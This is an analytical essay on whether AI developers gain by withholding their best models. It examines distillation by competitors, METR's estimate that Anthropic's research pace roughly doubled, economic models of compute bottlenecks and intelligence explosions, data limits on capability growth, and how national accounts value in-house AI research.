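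China rejects the claims, and the American companies have a commercial interest in making them. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the American companies are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission. The effect of the collection is harder to establish than its scale, because nobody knows how good the Chinese models would have been without it, but DeepSeek's results with R1 suggest that 16 million good examples could help a lot.

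If the accusations are right, these competitors can't start copying a model until it is on sale, so each month of delay sets them back by up to a month.

Developers can make copying harder without withholding the model. The agencies recommend checking identities more strictly, showing suspected copiers less detailed reasoning, and secretly switching their accounts to a weaker model. An honest customer mistaken for a copier would then get worse answers without knowing why. These measures also miss copiers who buy records of other people's conversations, a trade that Tom's Hardware describes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

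Withholding the teacher doesn't fully protect its abilities if the developer sells a student, because competitors can train on the student's answers and pick up some of them. Something similar may already have happened between companies. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American developer Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude, as the US agencies' account suggests, Inkling may have gained some of Claude's abilities through Kimi.

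The risk of copying gives developers a reason to sell finished work instead of access to a model. A competitor who buys a repaired program or a drug candidate gets one result, without the reasoning behind it or the chance to ask the model millions more questions. Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless put Fable and Astra on general sale in 2026, months after both had complained publicly about distillation, so they evidently didn't consider the risk large enough to give up the revenue.

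## How much does internal use speed up AI research?

Developers often say that their own models speed up their research, but outsiders can rarely check how much. The best independent estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, whose researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

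The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, such as making a program pass a set of tests. METR is less sure how much faster the models improved at vaguer work, which would include deciding what research is worth doing.

### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people and worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewing about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it received, including test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, the amount of code each team produced, spending on AI agents, and years of figures on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic refused a few requests and kept some sensitive topics out of the interviews.

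METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety research and making models more capable.

METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could delete any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it could say about the deletions only that Anthropic had made them and whether the findings depended on the deleted material. The findings did depend on that material, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have METR's conclusions and the benchmark scores, but not the evidence that METR considered stronger.

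The full report might not settle the question either. METR says much of the missing evidence has several plausible interpretations, and its own researchers disagreed about it. Most researchers on the project came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled. They had reason to expect less, because research gets harder as it advances and depends heavily on compute. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so the team at least hadn't set out to confirm this result.

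METR read both the public and the private version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR made this criticism even though it acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing the redactions.

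### The benchmark trend

The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. It combines scores from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, for about 300 models, as hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The index uses item response theory, a method also used to grade exams, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. Two models can then be compared even if they took different tests. In a common form of the method, the share of a benchmark that a model solves is

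1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 0.1, a model solves 50 percent of the benchmark when its ability equals the difficulty, 95 percent when its ability is 30 points higher, and 98 percent when it is 40 points higher. A few lucky or unlucky answers can therefore move a model's index score by several points when the model does very well on a benchmark, as models now do on many of Anthropic's.

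Analysts measure acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. METR split Anthropic's scores at October 2025 and got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

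The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR made other choices in its analysis, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Estimates of the acceleration also depend on whether they include unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Suppose the old pace was 13 points a year, and in the past year the best model on sale improved by 22 points and the best internal model by 25. An outsider would calculate an acceleration of 1.7, while an employee would calculate 1.9. Mowshowitz argues that the internal scores also rule out the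 possibility that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, without a lasting change in pace.

Combining released and unreleased models can also create a false appearance of acceleration. Suppose models improve by a steady 13 points a year, and customers always get them four months after staff do. An analyst who dates older models by their public release, but the newest by when staff got it, will see a rise of about 17 points in the last year, or 1.3 times the true rate. METR saw Anthropic's internal records and could date the models consistently, but anyone combining public release dates with leaked scores could easily make this mistake.

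### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it calls this number very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic used much more compute in 2026 than in 2025, but its training compute was already growing quickly, so that growth had already contributed to the earlier pace of progress.

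Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. They could include hiring, more chips for experiments or a better training method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models don't easily explain METR's result, because developers were already selling them during much of METR's comparison period.

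The 80 percent figure can also be used to roughly estimate how much AI speeds up research. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation gives 1.2 if the pace has risen only to 1.3, and 2.1 if it has risen to 3. These estimates leave out the help Anthropic's staff already got from AI before October 2025, so the total speed-up is probably somewhat larger.

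uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, includes METR's reasons why the acceleration could be lower or higher than it estimates. The AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers, where models may improve fastest, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model is in practice.

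Anthropic's own estimates were similar to METR's, but the company was more reassuring in public than in private. Its public *Risk Report* in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

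| Estimate | Speed-up or acceleration | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public *Risk Report* | Less than 2 | August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | September 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | Before METR's assessment |
| METR, Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | November 2026 |
| METR, all developers' benchmark scores | 1.4 | November 2026 |
| METR, overall judgment | About 2 (1.3–3) | November 2026 |

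The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic promised to watch for certain levels of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its models posed little risk of catastrophe in July, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading the assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration".

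Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to ETV Bharat, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's staff give much higher numbers. In informal polls on Slack, employees using the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

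METR considers the polls very weak evidence because employees answered with little thought and a person's own productivity isn't the same as the company's pace. A researcher who used to make one chart a day might now make twelve, but each of the eleven extra charts is probably less useful than the one she would have made anyway.

People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. Models have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but developers may well still misjudge the tools' effect. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

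The answers also depend on the survey question. METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed their work, and the median answers were that it made them 3 times as fast but made what they produced only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The same people put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. Speed can rise more than value when people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do.

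Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for such claims. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would do equally well without any AI if its technical employees did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay considers it very unlikely that Mythos had achieved this. By the same definition, the later polls would mean that an employee with the newest model does more than two weeks of unaided work in a day.

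The amount of code Anthropic produces is a more objective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. In one simple version of the calculation, coding takes a constant share s of a researcher's working time, and producing 8 times as much code multiplies her total output by 8^s. Her output doubles if she spends a third of her time coding and rises by about half if she spends a fifth.

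This assumes that each new line of code is as useful as an old one. If AI writes code twice as long as necessary, the researcher who spends a third of her time coding gets a gain of only 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, which he published in July, four months before the assessment.

### How much do agents do?

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its AI agents put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human staff. If an agent's day were as valuable as a person's, OpenAI would have had 4.1 times as much labor as its staff alone provided. If an agent's day were worth a quarter as much, the total would be about 1.8 times. The 3.1 figure doesn't show which is closer, because it includes any days agents spent on work that produced nothing useful.

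OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 of inference a day, or about $150,000 a year. This suggests that OpenAI considers the help worth the expense, but not that it doubles anyone's output. If a researcher costs the company $1 million a year, a 15 percent gain in productivity would cover that expense.

By Anthropic's own index, Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the index, so the ratings may share a bias about what counts as leading.

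METR's interviews suggest that AI working alone plays a smaller role. Employees said AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. According to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Both accounts could be right, since Claude might lead a quarter of the work without leading any of the most important parts.

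### Why faster coding is not equally faster progress

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster. If a share f of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

times as fast. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, of which four go to coding. If AI makes the coding 10 times as fast, those four weeks shrink to two working days. The project still takes 6.4 weeks, so it is finished only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, the other six weeks would limit the gain to 1.7.

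| Share of the work that gets faster | 3 times as fast | 12 times as fast | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 2 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.7 | 10 |

A twelvefold gain on about 55 percent of the work would double the overall pace. Anthropic's employees could therefore be right about the tasks they had in mind when they answered the poll, and METR could be right about the company as a whole. If Claude led 26 percent of the work and that work took no human time, this alone would make the overall pace about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74 percent would still take as long as before.

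The formula can underestimate the speedup because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When coding takes much less time, a researcher can switch to methods that require more of it. She might test ten versions of an idea instead of spending a week working out which is most promising. She can also run several projects at once, so that one moves forward while another waits for her attention.

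It can also be too optimistic, because someone has to check the extra code that faster coding produces and decide which of the extra results matter. If a team finishes 12 times as many experiments but can discuss only twice as many, most of the results will go unexamined unless another model can judge them reliably.

### When experiments need scarce compute

A researcher with a hundred new ideas still needs chips to test them. Testing ideas on small models takes little compute, but some methods that work on a small model fail on a large one, and each large test uses compute that others in the company want. So more labor will speed up research only to the extent that it can replace compute.

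Economists describe this with a production function, a formula for how much output a combination of inputs produces. In a common version,

Y = (½Lʳ + ½Kʳ)^(1/r)

Y is the pace of research, L is research labor from people and AI, and K is the compute available for experiments. All three equal 1 before AI arrives. The number r sets how easily labor can replace compute, and economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). An elasticity of zero means labor can't replace compute at all. With an elasticity above 1, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute.

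The table shows how the pace of research changes if compute stays the same and research labor rises by the amounts Anthropic's employees reported, about 6 times with Mythos 5 and 12 times with the newest model.

| Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 6 times the labor | Pace with 12 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 2.6 | 3.1 | 5.3 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labor could more than double the pace. The formula then gives the same results as Amdahl's law when half of the work is waiting for compute and doesn't get faster.

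Published estimates of the elasticity cover almost the whole range of the table. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got an elasticity of about 2.6 when they compared labor with total research compute. The estimate fell close to zero when they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so that a given amount of compute can run fewer of them each year. Four companies over eleven years gave them too little data to choose between the two estimates. The labor in their data was also human, and AI agents may substitute for compute more or less easily than people do.

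We also can't infer the elasticity from METR's estimate of a doubled pace. A twelvefold rise in labor with an elasticity of 0.5 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, while a fourfold rise with an elasticity of 1 makes it exactly twice as fast. Further gains in AI labor would help a lot in the second case but hardly at all in the first.

METR looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell whether chips for experiments were plentiful or the shortage just hadn't become serious yet.

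AI can also reduce the compute that research needs. An agent might find a bug before a large run starts, stop a failing experiment after an hour instead of a week, or rewrite a program to run on half as many chips. If such savings let the same chips support twice as many experiments, K effectively doubles, and the pace can double even with an elasticity of zero. Large savings would therefore weaken the compute argument considerably. But the savings are limited, because every experiment needs some compute and some questions about large models may only be answerable at large scale.

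### Will the acceleration continue?

A twofold speed-up in research could be a one-time gain, after which progress continues at a steady, higher rate. It could also compound, with each model making the next faster to build. According to METR's description of their paper, Cunningham and colleagues model whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

Whether AI research keeps accelerating depends on whether AI tools improve faster than the research gets harder. Suppose each new generation of models takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. If each generation also makes researchers 1.8 times as fast as the last one did, the time between generations shrinks from 12 months to 10 and then to a little over 8. If each makes them only 1.3 times as fast, the time grows from 12 months to almost 14 and then to 16. In both cases researchers build the next generation sooner than they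 could without AI, so we can't tell which case applies from a single measurement showing that AI has doubled their pace. METR says only that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of recent trends puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both forecasts assume that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the first. This assumption matters because, under Amdahl's law, going from 90 to 99 percent automation raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100, while going from 25 to 50 percent raises it only from 1.3 times to 2.

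In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found that agents were much better at the technical work than at producing good research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic has since trained better models. But if agents still fail in this way, automating the engineering will mostly produce more results that people reject.

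In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the growing use of agents at OpenAI may show that employees are giving them more work, not that the agents have become much better at research.

All three works appeared before METR's assessment, by September at the latest, so none of them reflects its findings about Anthropic's unreleased models. Other skeptics had also expected a smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. The assessment makes that forecast look doubtful for Anthropic, though METR's own range starts at 1.3. It doesn't rebut Naam's argument, because it covers only one company and OpenAI's research may not have sped up as much.

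### What does the newest model add?

Competitors can buy almost the same help, so when a developer withholds its newest model, its advantage over them is only the difference between that model and the best one on sale. Anthropic's polls allow a rough guess at this difference. Employees reported gains of about 6 times with Mythos 5, a close relative of Fable 5, which is on sale, and 12 times with the newest internal model.

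If the polls are accurate and the elasticity is 0.5, the newest model raises the pace of research by about 8 percent compared with Mythos 5. Over a four-month delay, the developer would gain about nine days on a competitor that used Fable and had the same compute and staff. If both gains in the polls are three times too high and the elasticity is 1, the newest model raises the pace by 41 percent, and the developer gains about seven weeks. Both sets of assumptions are roughly consistent with METR's estimate that the overall pace has doubled.

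A nine-day lead would hardly justify giving up billions of dollars in sales, but a seven-week lead might, especially if the developer could gain another seven weeks with each new model.

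## Can capability keep growing without wide use by customers?

A lead of a few weeks would matter much more if a developer could add another few weeks with every new model. To do so without selling its models, the developer would have to keep improving them without learning from customers' work. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible, partly because they are answering different questions. Some ask whether a developer working alone could build AI that excels at AI research, and others ask whether it could build AI that excels at everything, including medicine, management and war. A developer might be able to build the first kind of AI even if it couldn't build the second.

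### Skill needs practice

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that a data center full of automated researchers would not produce AI that is superhuman at everything. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The argument has five steps:

1. AI models get good at the tasks they can practice, and this skill carries over only weakly to other tasks.
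2. AI companies lack the data to practice most jobs. The internet is full of advice about negotiating, but has few step-by-step records of people doing it.
3. Better sample efficiency, which means learning more from each example, doesn't help when there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap. Researchers can't tell whether a simulation resembles a job they don't understand, and some of the information, such as what buyers will prefer, doesn't exist until someone offers them a product.
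5. Developers therefore have to put their models to work throughout the economy to make them good at most jobs.

Software is the main exception, because the internet contains the programs themselves as well as writing about them. Reed guesses that without the internet, teaching models to program as well as they do now would have taken people tens of billions of hours. At $50 an hour, 20 billion hours would cost $1 trillion. If every profession needed that many hours, no developer could afford to hire experts instead of learning from customers.

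The argument depends mostly on its first step. Reed supports that step with a description by Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI models. One of its engineers spends about a week on each task, which is meant to fix a single failure seen in a frontier model. If practice on one task improved performance on many others, developers would have less need to fix failures one at a time. But a developer whose models were improving broadly might still pay to fix the faults its customers complain about.

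Reed accepts that developers can be their own customers for coding and for some legal, marketing and communications work. A developer with thousands of employees also has accountants and recruiters, and it can train its models on their work. He also suggests that a developer could build factories and have the workers wear cameras, though this would be slow and expensive. His argument therefore shows that a model needs access to the work, and that selling the model widely is only one way to get that access.

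### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) also expects AI to learn mainly from being used. He thinks people are useful at work mostly because they learn from their mistakes and get to know their workplace, whereas a model loses most of what it picked up when a session ends. If developers solve this problem, called continual learning, copies of a model could do thousands of jobs and pool what they learn, so a single model would in effect learn every job in the economy. It might then become superintelligent without better algorithms, but only if many employers used it. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

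In August 2026, Patel wrote in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that, with continual learning, a release delay like that of Mythos would deprive a developer of about four months of experience, and that a competitor with a weaker model could catch up by releasing it sooner.

This would be a strong reason to sell, but only once continual learning works. In June 2025 Patel gave a 50 percent chance that AI would learn office work as easily as a person by 2032. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied that he would give the same odds for the end of 2028, because automated AI research would find the method sooner. But in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel found it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century.

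In the same essay, he expects diminishing returns from additional workplaces. If every tenfold increase in workplaces halved a model's remaining mistakes, going from one workplace to 1,000 would eliminate 88 percent of its original mistakes, and going from 1,000 to a million would eliminate only another 11 percent. In that case, a developer could get most of the benefit from a limited trial with selected partners, like the one Anthropic ran with Mythos Preview.

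Selling a model widely doesn't guarantee useful data either, since customers must first agree to let the developer train on their work. Patel expects developers to offer discounts to customers who agree, and perhaps to withhold their best models from those who don't.

### Where the value of AI comes from

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett took a different route to a similar conclusion in 2025. They argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will change the economy by doing ordinary jobs, well before it takes over research:

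1. Research explains only about a fifth of the growth in US labor productivity since 1988. Productivity grew by 1.9 percent a year, of which private research contributed about 0.2 percentage points and public research perhaps as much again.
2. The economy spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor, so AI that can do ordinary jobs is worth far more.
3. Research takes more than reasoning. Erdil and Barnett looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that reasoning alone was enough for only 6. The others involve things like preparing tissue samples and running equipment.
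4. AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, and companies would already have automated many of them.
5. Most of AI's value will therefore come from wide use, and the public will notice the disruption before AI transforms science.

None of these steps includes the claim that a model needs customers to learn. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a co-author wrote that he expects AI to eventually match or surpass people in virtually every field, and that this doesn't contradict the essay's claim about where the value will come from.

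The third step is also much weaker for AI research than for medicine, because AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Nothing suggests that AI was doing a similar share of office work elsewhere. Patel puts the pay of the world's knowledge workers at tens of trillions of dollars a year. If it is $20 trillion, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, at an annual rate of $68 billion, was about a third of a percent of it. Revenue understates how much work the models do, since they cost much less than people, but AI does seem to do a larger share of AI research than of most office work.

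The second step compares value to the whole economy, but a developer decides based on value to itself. Research that adds little to national productivity can still be a developer's most valuable use of its chips.

### The software feedback loop

The opposing view starts with the possibility that AI could improve its own software fast enough to make up for the lack of customers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, calculate how fast progress could become once AI can do all AI research. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast. The amount of compute stays the same, and better software leads to more AI labor, which leads to better software. Each time the software doubles in quality, the time to the next doubling changes by a factor of

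2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here r is the number of times the software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is below 1, progress slows because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI researchers improve. The number p measures how much additional research labor helps when many researchers work in parallel and compute is fixed. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimates are 1.2 for r and 0.3 for p, so at first each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the last.

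They assume that AI software has recently doubled every three months, and that full automation would at first make this about eight times as fast, or one doubling every 11 days. They also lower r as the software approaches its physical limits. With their middle estimates, progress speeds up for the first seven doublings and then slows, and the software doubles about 24 times in the first year. That equals six years of software progress at the recent pace, or three years of overall AI progress, because they credit software with half of recent AI progress and compute with the other half. Across all their simulations, the chance of at least three years of progress in one year is about 60 percent, and the chance of at least ten is about 20 percent.

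The estimate of r is fragile. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4 for image recognition software, raise it to 4 to include other kinds of improvement, and lower it to 1.2 after three more adjustments. If the final figure were a fifth too high, progress would slow from the start. They call the estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

If labor can replace compute in AI research only as easily as it replaces capital in manufacturing, Erdil and Barnett expect a shortage of compute for experiments to end the loop before software has improved tenfold.

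Davidson and Houlden's calculation doesn't include customers. That makes sense for AI research, where the developer's own experiments supply the feedback. But concluding that the resulting AI would also excel at other work requires assuming that better software will keep raising general capability as much as it has in recent years. During those years, developers were also adding new data from users and paid experts. Without more of that data, the same software improvements might raise skills outside AI research less.

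### Substitutes for customers

AI research is an unusually easy skill for a model to practice without customers. A reader of the AI newsletter Interconnects suggests rewarding a model when its idea makes another AI system perform better, or when it correctly predicts the result of a training run. The developer can check both on its own computers, at least for small systems, and can use the skill in its own research.

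For other work, a developer can build simulations. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours of training. Chess has exact rules and a clear winner. Reed also describes a 12-hour board game for which he spends weeks preparing a strategy, and the other players make it useless within minutes. A simulation of filing expense reports could be about as faithful as one of chess, but negotiating a merger is much more like Reed's board game.

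Developers also pay people for practice material. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes recent gains on tests partly to "billions of dollars" spent on PhDs, doctors and other experts who write questions and example answers. Neither gives a breakdown, but we can make a rough estimate from Mechanize's description. If each practice task takes an engineer a week, at $10,000 a week, and each of 1,000 occupations needs 100 tasks, the total is $1 billion, about a sixth of what Anthropic spent on research compute in the first half of 2026.

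This calculation allows $1 million per occupation, while Reed's guess implied $1 trillion for programming alone. The figures differ a millionfold because they rest on different assumptions about how much a model already knows and how much practice on one task helps with others. If practice carries over well, experts are a cheap substitute for customers. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* takes a middle position, that practice sometimes carries over but each further task costs more to solve.

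Patel also takes this spending as a sign that developers expect models to remain poor at learning new jobs. He reasons that a developer that expected to automate its best researchers soon wouldn't need to teach models to make slides. But developers need to sell products now to pay for compute, so they would want models that can make slides even if they expected a breakthrough in three years.

That breakthrough is the third possible substitute for customers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that although today's algorithms would need millions of recordings of every job, which could take years or decades to collect, developers could use automated research to find better algorithms first. Forethought still expects the need for data to slow progress. People show that much better learning is possible. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person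 takes in only about a billion pieces of information in 30 years, and that the AI systems they imagine doing research would need about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses to learn.

Reed doubts that automated researchers could recognize a better way of learning without a variety of real problems to test it on. The researchers could at least compare methods on games, programming languages and fields of mathematics that are new to the model, though the method that does best on these might not be the best for learning a job like nursing.

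His point about missing examples also partly holds. Even a very quick learner has to start a job before she can get good at it, but she needs only a few months in one workplace, without anyone first recording a million others. Better algorithms would therefore reduce the outside access a developer needs, perhaps to a handful of partner companies.

In the sciences, a lack of customers may not be the main constraint. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* predicts that the pace of real-world experiments will limit automated research in chips, robotics and biomedicine. A developer could run its own laboratory or work with a drug company, but having more customers wouldn't speed up slow steps such as growing cells.

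### Results in checkable and uncheckable work

The best evidence that a developer can make progress without wide use by customers comes from mathematics. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI presented proofs from models that were not on sale. Anthropic also never sold Model 2, which was better than Mythos Preview at the company's own research tasks. Some of the training data for these models may have come from customers of older models, so the results don't show that a developer could do without any customers.

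Progress in code is harder to judge, because code that passes a test may still not do the job. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a test built from real programming problems. At that rate, a model that scores 80 percent would produce acceptable work only a little over 40 percent of the time. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a similar weakness in open-ended research.

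These results fit Reed's view that models improve fastest where their work is easy to score, but they don't show that customers would solve the problem. A customer who accepts a legal memo may not find out for years that it was wrong, so a developer could sell millions of memos and still learn little about which were good. Wide use helps most when customers soon find out whether the work succeeded.

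### What each version of the scenario needs

| Version of the scenario | Must the AI excel at AI research? | Must it excel at everything? | Where practice can come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: older or smaller models are on sale, the best stay inside | No, though the gap grows faster if it does | No | Customers of the models on sale, and staff |
| Strong: almost no sales, and the aim is better AI research | Yes | No | Staff, experiments, simulations and paid experts |
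| Strong: almost no sales until the AI can do nearly any job | Yes | Yes, or it must learn new jobs very quickly | The same, plus partners or businesses the developer owns |

Reed's argument hardly affects the weak version. While its staff use its best model, a developer can still learn from customers of an older model what real work looks like and where that older model fails. The developer learns less about how its best model would fail, but it keeps most of the benefit of having customers.

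A developer that sold almost nothing could still make its AI much better at research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that companies might focus on this instead of wider economic uses, and that AI progress could then speed up before most of the world knew. If Reed is right, the resulting AI would be excellent at mathematics and programming but have no experience of work such as running a hospital or selling a house. To give it that experience, its developer would have to put it to work in hospitals and businesses, where outsiders would see it.

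## How do national accounts record AI research done inside a company?

Statisticians value a company's own research largely at cost, so a training run that produces a far better model adds no more to GDP than an equally expensive run that fails.

The rules come from the System of National Accounts (SNA), a set of international guidelines. The United States adopts them as far as feasible, according to BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2021). US accounts still follow the 2008 edition. A new edition appeared in 2025, and that June the UN Economic and Social Council (2025) asked countries to help implement it.

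### How research became an investment

Until 2013, US statisticians treated a company's research as an expense, like electricity or paper. Companies still do this in their own accounts, as *The Evolving Treatment of R&D in the U.S. National Economic Accounts* (2020) points out. According to UNECE (2008), the UN's economic commission for Europe, the UN Statistical Commission decided in 2007 that research should count as investment and that statisticians should value it at cost. When the United States made the switch, its measured GDP rose by 3.6 percent with no extra production. The OECD attributes the rise mainly to counting research as investment.

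Because of this difference, a developer can report a loss to its shareholders while adding billions to GDP. If two thirds of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 went to research, counting that share as investment would turn its $567 million operating loss into a surplus of about $6 billion before depreciation.

When a company does research for itself (own-account R&D), no sale sets a price for the result, so statisticians use cost as a substitute. The Australian Bureau of Statistics quotes the 2008 rule that such research may "by convention" be valued at the sum of its costs, "including the cost of unsuccessful R&D". The BEA in the US similarly uses market prices where it can and production costs where it can't, according to its paper *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System*.

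According to BEA's handbook chapter *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), the cost of in-house research includes wages, purchased inputs such as electricity, and wear on equipment such as chips. Since 2018, BEA has also added a return on that equipment, roughly what its owner could expect to earn from it, so the recorded value is a little higher than the cost alone.

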